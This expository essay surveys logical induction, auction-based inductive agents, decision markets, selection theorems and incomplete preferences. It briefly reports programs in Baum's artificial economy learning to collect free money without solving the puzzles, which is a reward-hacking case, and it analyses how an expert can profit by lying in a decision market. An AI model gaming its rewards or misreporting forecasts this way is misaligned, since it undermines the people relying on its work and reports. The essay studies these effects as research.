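The agent sets its prices by working out what the traders would order at each price. In the simple case of one claim, it looks for the price at which their orders cancel. Suppose one trader orders 2(0.8 − *p*) claims at price *p* and another orders 3(0.5 − *p*). Their combined order is 3.1 − 5*p*, which is zero at a price of 0.62. At that price the first trader buys 0.36 of a claim, the second sells 0.36, and the agent has nothing at stake. If the traders together would buy at every price, the agent sets the price at 1, where a buyer can't gain. If they would sell at every price, it sets the price at 0.

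Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer had used this method in 2005 to forecast ordinary events, and called it defensive forecasting. The forecaster needs to know the opponent's strategy but nothing about the events. The forecasts must still be well calibrated if that strategy would make money from badly calibrated ones.

With many claims, an order for one can depend on the prices of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a rule that adds the net order for each claim to its price, keeping the result between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that if this rule is continuous, it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, traders in total buy only claims that cost 1 and sell only claims that cost 0, so they can't gain in any world. The program can't always find these prices exactly, so on day *n* it tries lists of fractions until it finds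 one at which the combined order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Those gains add up to at most $1 over all time.

A logical inductor has to do this for all efficient traders at once, not just for one. Svozil (2026) shows in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* that for every program that trades a single asset, there is a computable sequence of prices on which it never profits. The price falls whenever the program has bought and rises whenever it has sold short. A program that buys one share, then shorts one, then holds none would face prices of 100, 90, 99 and 108.9, and lose 19. But a second program that knows how those prices are computed can profit at every step.

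A program can list the traders by going through every pair of a computer program and a time limit. It treats any program that runs over its limit as placing no order. On day *n*, the agent pools the first *n* traders on the list into a single firm and sets prices against the firm's total order.

The firm puts each trader on a budget before adding up the orders, because otherwise a reckless trader's losses could hide a clever trader's gains. A trader with a budget of *b* dollars has to stop once it has lost *b* dollars in some plausible world, and the firm scales down any order that could push its losses past *b*. The firm includes a copy of trader number *k* for every whole-dollar budget *b* and multiplies that copy's orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.

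Now suppose some trader could exploit the prices. Its losses have a limit, so one of its copies has a large enough budget to trade exactly as the original does. That copy's profits grow without limit, and the firm receives a fixed fraction of them. All the other copies can lose at most

Σₖ Σ_b *b* × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ = $2

between them. The firm's profits would then grow without limit as well. But the agent has set its prices so that the firm never makes even $1, so no efficient trader can exploit them.

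### A sceptic runs out of money

Budgets also explain how the prices improve over time. Suppose a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof that it does. Sentence *n* states that the program outputs one of these values when given *n*. Each sentence is a theorem, because running the program proves it, but the run for sentence *n* doesn't finish until day 2*n*.

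A trader called the believer trades on the pattern. It buys one claim on sentence *n* on day *n* if the price is below 0.9, then waits for the proof before buying again. A sceptic with a budget of $2 sells as many claims as the believer will buy at 0.6.

| Day | Believer's net worth if the new sentence is false | Believer's net worth if it is true | Sceptic's remaining budget if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
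| 1 | −$0.60 | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| 2 | −$0.20 | $0.80 | $1.20 |
| 4 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.80 |
| 8 | $0.60 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| 16 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $0 |

On day 32 the believer tries to buy again, but the sceptic has no money left. The agent can balance the believer's order only by raising the price to 0.9, where the believer stops buying. Another trader with the same strategy and a limit of 0.99 would push the price of sentence 32 close to 1 on day 32, although the proof doesn't arrive until day 64.

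The general theorem holds however long the proofs take. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, then the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows. If the proofs take until day 2*n*, day 2ⁿ, or much longer, the believer just waits between purchases. It might not have time to check whether a proof has appeared, so the trader in the theorem's full proof runs the check for as long as it can and treats a sentence as unsettled until the check finishes.

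### What else the traders enforce

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the other properties in the same way, by describing a trader who would get rich if the property failed. For instance, the price of each sentence must converge. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could make at least 20 cents on each rise. The trader in the proof never holds more than one claim, because its possible losses must be limited. If it bought 10 claims before the first rise, 100 before the next and then 1,000, it would profit from every batch, but its possible losses would grow without limit.

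The limiting prices are coherent in de Finetti's sense. Suppose *A* and *B* can't both be true, and the price of "*A* or *B*" stays above the sum of the prices of *A* and *B*. Once the deductive process has ruled out both being true, a trader can make de Finetti's three trades every day and collect the difference. The prices of theorems therefore converge to 1, those of refuted sentences to 0, and the rest to values that agree with a probability distribution over the consistent ways the world could be.

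The price of a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute never converges to 0 or 1. If it were falling towards 0, a trader could buy one share in the sentence at $½, another at $¼, then $⅛ and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 and accumulate any number of shares, all of which would pay in some plausible world.

Even before the limit, the prices begin to reflect logical relations between sentences that have not yet been used to settle any particular case. Suppose that in a series of groups of seven sentences, exactly three in each group are true. The prices in a group come to add up to about 3, even while the agent does not know which three are true.

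Where there is no usable pattern, the prices follow frequencies. If no efficient method can predict certain far-off digits of π, and a tenth of them are 7s, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1. The prices are also calibrated, in that the proportion of true claims among those priced at about 0.8 approaches 0.8 if it converges. The proportion may not converge if, for example, one unpredictable digit decides whether the first claim is true, another decides the next 10, another the next 100, and so on. A price of 0.5 is then right for every claim, but at any given time the great majority of the claims so far could be true, or the great majority could be false.

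Over time, a logical inductor's prices must also come to match its own expectation of its later prices, because otherwise a trader could make a riskless profit. Suppose the inductor prices a claim at 30 cents today, and prices a contract that pays the claim's price next month at 50 cents. A trader buys the claim and sells the contract, which leaves 20 cents. Next month the trader sells the claim at the new price and uses the proceeds to pay what it owes on the contract, so it keeps the 20 cents whatever the new price is.

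Because the agent has put a price on its own future price, this trader doesn't need to foresee the revision, as the trader in the Dutch book argument for conditionalization does. The result constrains only how the agent expects to revise its prices on average, and only in the long run.

Continuity prevents self-reference from undermining this kind of trust. For sentences of the form "The price of this sentence on day *n* will be below 0.8", the price on day *n* approaches 0.8 as *n* grows, so closely that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 0.8 it will fall on.

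### No guarantee on any particular day

All these results describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The algorithm would take an enormous amount of time to search through lists of fractions for suitable prices and check each list against every relevant combination of truth values.

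The prices might also be poor for a very long time. The proof that no trader can exploit them still allows trader number *k*, with a budget of *b* dollars, to make up to 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. If the believer were tenth on the list and had a budget of $1, its limit would be $6,144, the profit from 15,360 purchases at 0.6. It buys on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the last purchase would be on day 2¹⁵³⁵⁹. Most interesting traders would be much further down the list. The prices could improve before a trader reaches its limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

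A better algorithm couldn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while tracking its price. If the sentence is a theorem, we will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price will settle at a value below 1, so for some margin we will eventually see the price outside that margin after the computed day. No program can decide for every sentence of arithmetic whether it is a theorem, so no program can compute these days.

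Another theorem states that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether they satisfy the criterion. A logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23, or every price for the first billion years, were set to 0. It is therefore impossible to tell from an agent's prices so far whether it is a logical inductor. De Finetti's test, by contrast, applies to prices quoted on a single day.

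On any particular day, two logical inductors could disagree about almost anything. They must eventually agree about theorems and refuted sentences, and about the frequency of 7s among unpredictable digits. But their final prices can differ on sentences that the axioms leave undecided, because those prices depend on choices such as the order of the traders on the list and the weight each one gets. Similarly, the prices of the bond and the stock in the earlier market did not fix a single price for the state-1 claim.

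It is hard to say whose probabilities a logical inductor's prices are. In the Kelly bettors' market, the price is a wealth-weighted average of the bettors' credences, but many traders in a logical inductor have no credences to average. The one that compares *S* with "not not *S*" encodes only the fact that their prices should match. Probabilities for *S* appear only when the agent combines thousands of such facts, so they belong to the agent as a whole, if they belong to anyone.

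Logical induction is still relevant to research on how one program can reason about another. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the subject for mathematicians, describes programs that cooperate with another program only if they can prove a certain statement about it within a fixed budget. These programs treat a statement they have not yet proved as they would a false one. A logical inductor could instead assign the statement a price. However, it cannot decide which statements are worth thinking about or act on its prices, so agents that must act need a market in choices as well as beliefs.

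### Any unexploitable prices could come from a market

Garrabrant and colleagues show that one particular simulated market produces unexploitable prices. John Wentworth proves a converse in *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*. If no efficient trader can exploit a sequence of prices, then some market containing all the efficient traders has exactly those prices.

The proof adds one more trader, *M*, who always places the opposite of everyone else's combined order. If the others want to buy three claims, *M* sells three, so supply equals demand at the given prices. *M* can do this at any prices, even absurd ones, but only while its budget lasts, because it loses whatever the others gain. If the prices are unexploitable, the others' gains have an upper limit, so *M* can trade forever with a large enough budget, but if the prices are exploitable, *M* eventually goes bankrupt however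 large its budget is.

In the earlier example, *M* would take the sceptic's place. If the price of each new sentence stayed at 0.6, *M* would lose 40 cents on each one, and no finite budget would cover its losses. If the believer's profit halved with each purchase, from 40 cents to 20, then 10, and so on, *M* would lose 80 cents in total, which a budget of $1 would cover. The argument extends to infinitely many traders, provided their budgets add up to a finite amount.

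Wentworth compares the result to expected utility theorems, which show that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions can be described as maximising something. Like those theorems, it doesn't explain how the agent works. *M* is defined by what everybody else does, so it would balance the market at other prices too. The theorem therefore shows that a market could sustain the agent's prices, but not how the agent arrived at them. An agent that calculated its prices without any internal traders would still fit the description. Wentworth makes a similar point, that simulating a market isn't the only way to build a logical inductor.

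### Betting on what nobody can settle

A real betting market can't pay out in plausible worlds. *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025) describes bets on mathematics that people could settle through a payment network that checks proofs. Alice bets 50 units that Bob won't have a proof of some statement by a certain date, and Bob bets 10 that he will. These stakes imply a probability of 1/6. But this is the probability that Bob will have a proof in time, and it could be low even for a statement that everyone believes. For the same reason, the prices of a statement and its negation could add up to much less than 1. In a logical inductor, their sum approaches 1 even when neither can be proved.

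The same gap can occur in markets on ordinary events. In *Evidence Markets* (2026), traders submit the evidence that settles the market, so a trader's belief about the event can differ from their belief about how the market will settle. Traders might then hold back some of their evidence to increase their winnings, and the proposed design is meant to limit how much they can gain this way.

In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) look for a way to bet on statements that no observation or calculation will ever settle. "Bob will die" is verifiable, since if it is true we will find out. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, and a contract on it can pay $1 now, which the holder must return if Bob dies. But many mathematical statements have the form "there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, something holds", and these may be neither verifiable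 nor falsifiable.

Testing such a statement on larger and larger ranges of numbers can be badly misleading. "There is a whole number at least as large as every other" is false, yet it is true of the numbers up to 10, up to 100 and up to any other limit, because the limit itself is the largest. If a contract on this statement paid according to the latest test, it would appear to be a winning contract every day.

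Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh replace the test with a game between the holder of the claim and an opponent. When the statement begins "there is an *x*", the holder must name a finite set of candidates. When it continues "for every *y*", the opponent chooses a finite set of cases to check. This goes on until only a calculation is left, and the holder wins $1 if the result is true. For example, if the claim is that there is a largest number and the holder names everything up to 1,000, the opponent names 1,001 and wins. The price of the claim is what traders will pay to play the holder's side.

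The price still doesn't have to equal anyone's credence. A trader who is certain that a suitable *x* exists but has no idea how to find one would pay little to play. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connect this to constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that proving something exists requires a way of producing it. For someone who rejects that view, the game has the same fault as the bet between Alice and Bob, because it rewards finding things as well as being right.

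Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also criticise logical induction for depending on a fixed set of axioms. The deductive process pays out on whatever follows from Peano arithmetic, so the traders never get to judge whether those axioms deserve belief. They would prefer an account in which people trust a formal theory because traders who rely on it make money.

### Where the logic comes from

The same complaint applies to logic itself, because the traders enforce a law that the designer has supplied. In a logical inductor, the prices of *S* and "not *S*" come to add up to 1 because every plausible world makes exactly one of them true. The rules for valuing a trader's holdings contain that assumption from the start. An earlier version of the theory supplied the law through an explicit rule that anyone holding claims on both *S* and "not *S*" could swap the pair for $1. If the two claims cost $0.50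 and $0.45, a trader could buy both for $0.95 and make a profit of $0.05 by swapping them.

Sam Eisenstat has formulated a version of logical induction based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false, so the prices of a sentence and its negation don't have to add up to 1. If the agent conditions on "*S* or not *S*", the ordinary rules of probability apply again.

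One can also start without a logic and see which one the trading rules produce. Suppose the market deals in any goods priced between $0 and $1, and the only fixed rule is that the market maker must never risk a loss. The market maker can then safely accept a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow in exchange for one that pays $1 only if it rains after a cloudy morning, because rain after a cloudy morning implies rain. A swap that is safe at any prices corresponds to an implication. Selling a good short corresponds to negation. The seller has to set aside $1 in case the price rises that far, so the position is worth $1 minus the price of the good. This matches the rule for "not" in a logic devised by the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, in which statements can be partly true.

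In a market like this, a good never has to turn out to be worth exactly $0 or $1. Its price could stay at $0.40 forever without anybody being wrong, and reading that price as a 0.4 probability that something is true would then be misleading.

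## An auction of strategies: pricing choices as well as beliefs

A logical inductor prices statements but does not choose actions. One way to make it act is to estimate the expected reward of each available action and take the action with the highest estimate, but a bet on an action's reward settles only if the agent takes that action.

Suppose an agent can take a $5 note, for a reward of 0.5, or a $10 note, for a reward of 1. For each note, traders can buy a contract that pays the reward if the agent takes that note and refunds the purchase price if it takes the other. If the $10 contract trades at 0.2 and the $5 contract at 0.5, the agent takes the $5 note. A trader who bought the $10 contract because it was underpriced gets the 0.2 back, and whoever sold it loses nothing, so the price can be 0.2 again the next day.

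The sceptic who bet against theorems went broke when they were eventually proved, but an agent that underprices an action doesn't take it, so it never sees the result that would correct the price. Scott Garrabrant showed in 2017 that a logical inductor can stay stuck this way forever if one trader starts with most of the wealth and uses it to hold down the price of the better action. The agent then loses half its possible reward every day, and no trader can profit from the mistake.

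### Promises that the agent has to test

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not use prices on untaken actions. In each round the agent chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and receives a reward, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The theory does not specify the reward the other options would have given.

The agent is judged against a class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

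The agent may underestimate its rewards, but it must not overestimate them on average. If *e*ₜ is its estimate in round *t* and *r*ₜ its reward, then the average of *e*ₜ − *r*ₜ over the first *T* rounds must eventually stay below any given positive number.

The agent must also have grounds for rejecting any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. In some rounds, it tests the hypothesis by taking the option the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of *r*ₜ − *h*ₜ over those tests, where *r*ₜ is the reward received and *h*ₜ is the reward promised. If the hypothesis outpromises the agent in infinitely many rounds, its record at those rounds must fall without limit.

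One hypothesis recommends the $10 note and promises a reward of 1. If an agent always takes the $5 note and estimates 0.5, the promise exceeds its estimate in every round, so it has to test the hypothesis. Each test brings exactly the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0. The agent therefore has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis, and its estimate must be 1 in all but finitely many rounds. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, its rewards must also average 1, which means it takes the $10 note almost every time.

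A simpler rule would follow whichever hypothesis had earned the most when tested, but then the choice of test days could decide the result. Suppose the agent picks a number from a list each day and receives that number as its reward. One hypothesis always picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above ½, if there is one. If the agent tests the first hypothesis only on days when every number is below ½, it will look worse than the second. Promises remove this bias, because a hypothesis that picks the largest number and promises exactly that reward will keep its promise on any set of test days.

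### How the auction works

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent from an auction. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero. In every round, it recommends an option and promises a reward, then bids the promised amount or its whole account, whichever is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and adopts the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that recommends the $5 note and promises 0.9 loses 0.4 whenever it wins with a bid of 0.9.

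Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(*ni*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. No account can go below zero, so the bids can exceed the rewards by at most the total allowance. Over 1,000 rounds that total is about 12.3, which limits the agent's average overestimate to about 0.012 per round. This limit shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

Each hypothesis's own allowance still adds up to infinity. Whenever a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, its account must have held less than it promised, because otherwise it would have bid the full amount. If this happens infinitely often, the hypothesis has lost an unlimited allowance on its tests, which is the bad record that the second condition requires.

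The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses. Without it, a hypothesis could work out the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

Learning can be extremely slow. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the $5 note and promises 0.5, the tenth recommends the $10 note and promises 1, and the others can be ignored. If the first wins the opening round, it can afford to bid 0.5 from then on. The tenth can't outbid it until its accumulated allowance passes 0.5, in about round 3 × 10²¹. After one win, the tenth has enough money to bid 1 in every later round. With an allowance of 1/(*i*²√*n*), which also satisfies the proof, the tenth would take over around round 660. But the limit on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds would rise from 0.012 to 0.10, because the larger allowances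 would also pay for more tests of bad hypotheses.

### What the agent learns

If in each round the agent can efficiently find an option that is sure to pay at least a certain amount, its average reward eventually reaches the average of those amounts. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises the guaranteed amount, as with the $10 note.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as immunity to schemes for extracting money, but the immunity holds only on average. Suppose that each day the agent can refuse a set of bets and receive 0.5, or accept it and receive a certain 0.3. Some hypothesis recommends accepting and promises a reward of 1. Since the agent can't keep estimating 1, the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, so the agent must test it infinitely often and lose 0.2 each time. The tests become rarer and the average loss goes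 to zero, but whoever offers the bets collects an unlimited total without risk. A logical inductor's prices would not allow that. The difference comes from having to act, since an agent that stopped testing bad promises might also miss a good one.

Similar results hold for random rewards. If an option's expected reward is easy to compute, the agent's average reward is eventually at least as high as the average of those expected rewards. The proof uses a hypothesis that promises slightly less than the expected reward, so its record improves over many tests and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same argument works for sequences that are unpredictable only in practice. Offered a choice between 0.6 for certain and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π, an ideal Bayesian would calculate the digit. If nobody can predict such digits efficiently, this agent learns to take the 0.6.

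The auction's agent can also handle options whose payoffs depend on its own choice. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both payoffs before choosing would contradict itself, because whichever option it expected to take, the other would look better. The auction's agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time, since the second option pays 0 every time the agent tests it.

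Two such agents can also play against each other. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each agent must eventually average at least 0.3, because it can guarantee that much by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play giving both players more than 0.3, some pair of agents settles arbitrarily close to it. For example, two agents could cooperate in most rounds and estimate their reward at 0.6, testing the hypothesis "defect, and get 1" only in rounds when the other player also defects. Defecting then earns 0.3 in every test, less than the 1 predicted, so both agents can reject the hypothesis.

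Each agent considers only the current round's reward, so the cooperation here doesn't come from fear of later retaliation. It depends on how the agents schedule their tests. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that agents will reach it.

### Decision markets and the price of randomness

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each possible action, the decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast, and the markets on the other actions are void. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* how a trader can profit in such a market by lying.

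A company will invest in either solar or wind power. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and voids the solar market, so the expert earns nothing for correcting the solar price. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert then expects to earn 2/9 under a proper scoring rule, and loses nothing on the false report because the wind market is void. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains that this manipulation requires both void markets and prices that affect which markets are void.

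The company can fix this by choosing at random, giving every action a positive probability, and dividing each score by the probability of the action it took. Suppose it takes the action with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. An honest expert's correction to the solar forecast is then scored only 5% of the time, but that score is multiplied by 20, so the expected score is still 2/9, or about 0.22. Lying about wind would lower the expert's expected score by 0.32, to −0.10. Chen and colleagues prove that a market can't give every trader this incentive to be honest unless every action has some chance of being chosen.

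This requires the company to sometimes make what it considers the worse investment. With these forecasts the sacrifice is small, because solar's chance of a profit is only 7 percentage points lower than wind's. If one of the options could bankrupt the company, even a 1% chance of taking it might be too much. Making that chance smaller increases the amount the expert can win or lose, which is already 13.3 on the correction to solar when the company picks solar 5% of the time. Traders may also doubt that the company would carry out a choice it thinks is bad.

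Random choice also solves a problem that Hanson discusses in *Decision Selection Bias*. Boards may dismiss a chief executive when they have bad news, so the company's share price might be low in those cases even if the dismissal does no harm. If a coin flip determines the decision, the bad news can't influence it.

Chen and colleagues propose instead asking one expert to recommend an action and giving that expert a share of the profit. The company can then always follow the advice, but it can't combine what several experts know. The auction of hypotheses works similarly, in that the winner bets only on its own recommendation, which the agent then carries out, so every winning bid settles without random choices.

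Oesterheld and colleagues accept that most artificial agents can randomise, but they don't think rationality should require it. They also object to judging an agent by its regret, which here means how much more reward the best option would have given. Suppose someone who can predict an agent offers it two options. If *p* is the probability that the agent takes the first, the first gives a reward of ¼ + *p*/2 and the second gives *p*/4 more. An agent that always takes the first gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. One that always takes the second has no regret, because both options then give the same reward, but it gets only 0.25, a third of what the first agent gets.

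### Learning systems built as economies

In the 1980s, before this theory existed, the computer scientist John Holland designed learning systems in which simple rules bid for the right to act. Under his "bucket brigade" scheme, a rule pays its bid to the rules that acted before it, so the reward gradually passes back to the early steps. For example, if a rule bids 9 to finish a task that earns a reward of 10, the rule that set up that step receives the 9 and could have bid 8 and still made a profit.

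Holland's systems never learned to chain rules together to solve interesting problems. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, attribute this to the systems' property rights. Many rules were active at once and shared the reward, so a rule could profit just by being active when the reward arrived, even if it did harm. In Eric Baum's "Hayek machine", one program at a time owns the whole world. It buys the world from the previous owner, changes it, collects any reward and sells the world to the next bidder. Starting from random code, the system learned to solve almost all random puzzles that involved copying a stack of 200 coloured blocks, while competing methods could handle at most eight blocks.

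When Baum and Durdanovic let money appear from nowhere, the programs learned to collect it without solving the puzzles. The allowance in Oesterheld and colleagues' auction also creates money, so it must become negligible per round. Drawing the winner at random, with probability proportional to its bid, was just as damaging, and Baum and Durdanovic's system then never solved puzzles with more than six blocks.

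Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, put such systems into a common framework for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. In equilibrium, each program has an incentive to bid the total future reward it expects from the current situation, whereas the auction of hypotheses ignores the future. They also propose splitting the world into separate goods, so that a program needs to value only the part it uses. But the incentive in equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the system can't be exploited while it learns. *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, a later essay on the same parallels, concedes that presenting market prices as the ideal form of reward "would need a Dutch book type result".

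*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) runs a Hayek-style economy of language-model agents. All the agents use the same model with different instructions, and each can do only part of the task. The first time a newcomer is eligible to act, the system sets its bid just above the highest rival bid and then never changes it. The system therefore tests every eligible newcomer at least once, much as the second condition forces tests of hypotheses that promise more.

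On a set of competition mathematics problems, the best run with a small model rose from 15.9% to 57.0% correct, but the average run reached only 43.9%. The same model working alone without restrictions scored 51.9%. On questions about company filings, the full system averaged 52.5%. This fell to 48.0% without the auction, and to 26.0% when failed agents were not replaced with revised ones. Most of the benefit on that task seems to come from these replacements rather than from the prices.

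*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) gives each of a robot's goals its own bidder. In one test, the robot carries food to cats that may wander off, and each cat has a bidder trying to steer the robot towards it. A penalty proportional to the bid discourages exaggeration. Shabadi and Mallik prove that, under certain conditions, control goes to the bidder with the most to gain from it. A bidder that expects a reward of 0.9 with control and 0.85 without it should lose to one that expects 0.4 with control and 0.1 without it. Bids therefore measure the expected gain from control, so the winning bid can't be read as a forecast of reward.

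### Whose estimate the winning bid is

In Oesterheld and colleagues' auction, the winning bid is meant as a forecast, but it can differ from what the winner promised. If a winning hypothesis promises 1 but has only 0.6 in its account, the agent's estimate is 0.6, even if no hypothesis proposed that figure. The account limits how far the agent trusts a hypothesis with a short or disappointing record. A hypothesis can also keep promising 1 forever, but the agent must not overestimate on average. The estimate is therefore better attributed to the agent than to the winning hypothesis.

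It is still much less than a set of credences. The agent has an estimate only for the option it takes, and a different hypothesis may supply the estimate in the next round. If the agent takes a bet on rain in one round and a bet against the same rain in the next, the two conditions don't require those estimates to add up to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could give the agent the kind of coherence that a logical inductor's prices have.

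## Selection against exploitable agents: what it forces and what it leaves open

Logical inductors and the auction of hypotheses resist exploitation by design. Animals, companies and most neural networks contain no such market, but some researchers in AI alignment have argued that selection will make them behave as if they assigned probabilities.

1. If no combination of probabilities and utilities fits an agent's choices, then in some situations it will follow a dominated strategy, one that some available alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats. The agent wastes resources.

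2. Evolution, competition and training favour agents that waste less.

3. Agents that have been through enough selection therefore behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) credits early versions of the argument to the AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument's conclusion is only about behaviour, so the agent need not calculate with probabilities. The agent's prices are the trade-offs it accepts, its environment takes the place of the trader, and the unit of account is offspring, profit or reward.

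Wentworth turned the argument into a research programme in 2021. A selection theorem, in Wentworth's sense, describes what kind of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. Kelly betting is the clearest case. Suppose gamblers bet repeatedly at even odds on an event with a true probability of 0.6. Someone who stakes half their wealth each time has a larger expected profit per bet than someone who stakes the fifth that Kelly's rule prescribes. But over many bets, the first gambler almost certainly loses nearly everything, while the second grows rich. Selection favours Kelly bettors because they still have money, so we don't have to assume that anyone ought to value the logarithm of wealth.

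Even here, selection acts on the size of the stake, not on the reason for it. At even odds, a gambler with a credence of 0.7 who cautiously stakes half of what Kelly's rule recommends bets a fifth of their wealth, and does exactly as well as a gambler who bets a fifth for any other reason.

Wentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, expects the most important new theorems to be about designs that selection can find. Evolution and training seldom reach a design if every slightly different design performs badly. Both also select using limited samples of the environment, so they favour designs that still work when the environment changes a little.

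### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the first step needs a theorem that doesn't exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result about expected utility, assumes four conditions on an agent's preferences, and exploitation plays no part in it. Dutch book arguments concern exploitation but constrain only credences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are transitive and complete. Preferences are complete if, given any two options, the agent prefers one or considers them equally good.

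The fact that every theorem has premises doesn't justify assuming that selected agents have complete preferences, because whether they do is much of what the argument was supposed to settle.

A gap between an agent's buying and selling prices is different from indifference. In the three-state market, one agent would buy the state-1 claim only at 0 or below and sell it only at 0.4 or above, so at 0.2 it did neither. If it had been indifferent at 0.2, it would have sold at 0.21.

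Gaps in an agent's preferences can leave it open to exploitation, but it can protect itself by remembering the options it has given up. Suppose Ida owns a boat and can't rank it against a cottage. A dealer offers to swap her boat for the cottage, and then to give the boat back in exchange for the cottage and $100. Ida has nothing against either swap, so she might accept both and end up where she started with $100 less. She can prevent this by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the boat, she refuses to pay $100 to get it back and keeps the cottage. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the boat minus $100 to the cottage.

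The dealer might instead offer the boat plus $100 in the second swap. An owner who made only swaps she strictly preferred would refuse the first one and miss the $100. If Ida knows that both offers are coming, she can compare whole plans and see that swapping twice is better than keeping the boat. She therefore makes the first swap, after which she may either make the second or keep the cottage.

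Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a rule of this kind protects an agent from sure losses and from missing sure gains, even when the agent is uncertain what will happen. The agent's preferences don't have to be fully transitive, as long as no cycle of preferences contains a strict one.

Petersen argues that when Ida refuses the boat with the bill, she is only carrying out one of several plans that were acceptable at the start, so her refusal doesn't show that she ranks the cottage higher. For agents that can't foresee their options, Petersen proves that some gaps in their preferences always remain, however many choices they face. Still, a single run of choices, even a long one, may not be enough to tell Ida from someone with complete preferences.

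Recent work examines which rules such agents should follow when they face risk. Suppose a coin toss has put the boat in one sealed lot and the cottage in another, and the seller adds $100 to the first lot. Whichever way the coin fell, Ida has no preference between the contents of the two lots. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) argues that she must still prefer the first lot, because it gives her the same chances of a boat and a cottage as the second, plus $100. Over many such choices, people who take the first lot will end up with about as many boats and cottages as people who take the second, and more money. Selection could therefore favour them even though there is no Dutch book against the others.

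Gaps in preferences may also be detectable in data. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) gives each option an upper and a lower utility, so some pairs can be incomparable. With a suitable outside source of variation, statistics on a population's choices can rule out that everyone's preferences are complete. The paper applies the method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

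Bales suspects that completeness can be defended as a prediction about behaviour, but finds no exploitation argument for continuity, another of the four conditions. Someone who violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any chance of some disaster, however small. That may be unwise, but each penny reduces a risk, so there is no sure loss.

### Committees and markets

Two people who own the same cottage might answer the dealer differently because one of them used to own the boat. Their choices depend on a hidden state, here the memory of what they owned before. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) models such agents as committees. In its main example, an agent prefers pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to plain pizza, and likes both toppings together best, but won't swap one topping for the other. It behaves like a committee of two in which one member cares only about pepperoni, the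 other cares only about mushrooms, and either can veto a swap. Wentworth argues that with finitely many options, a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles.

A market is also a committee in this sense. Its traders accept any deal that leaves none of them worse off, and its hidden state is how wealth is divided among them. If Leo owned more of the wealth and Vera less, the market would put a higher price on a dry summer. But Vera won't give Leo her money, so the market has no preference between the two divisions.

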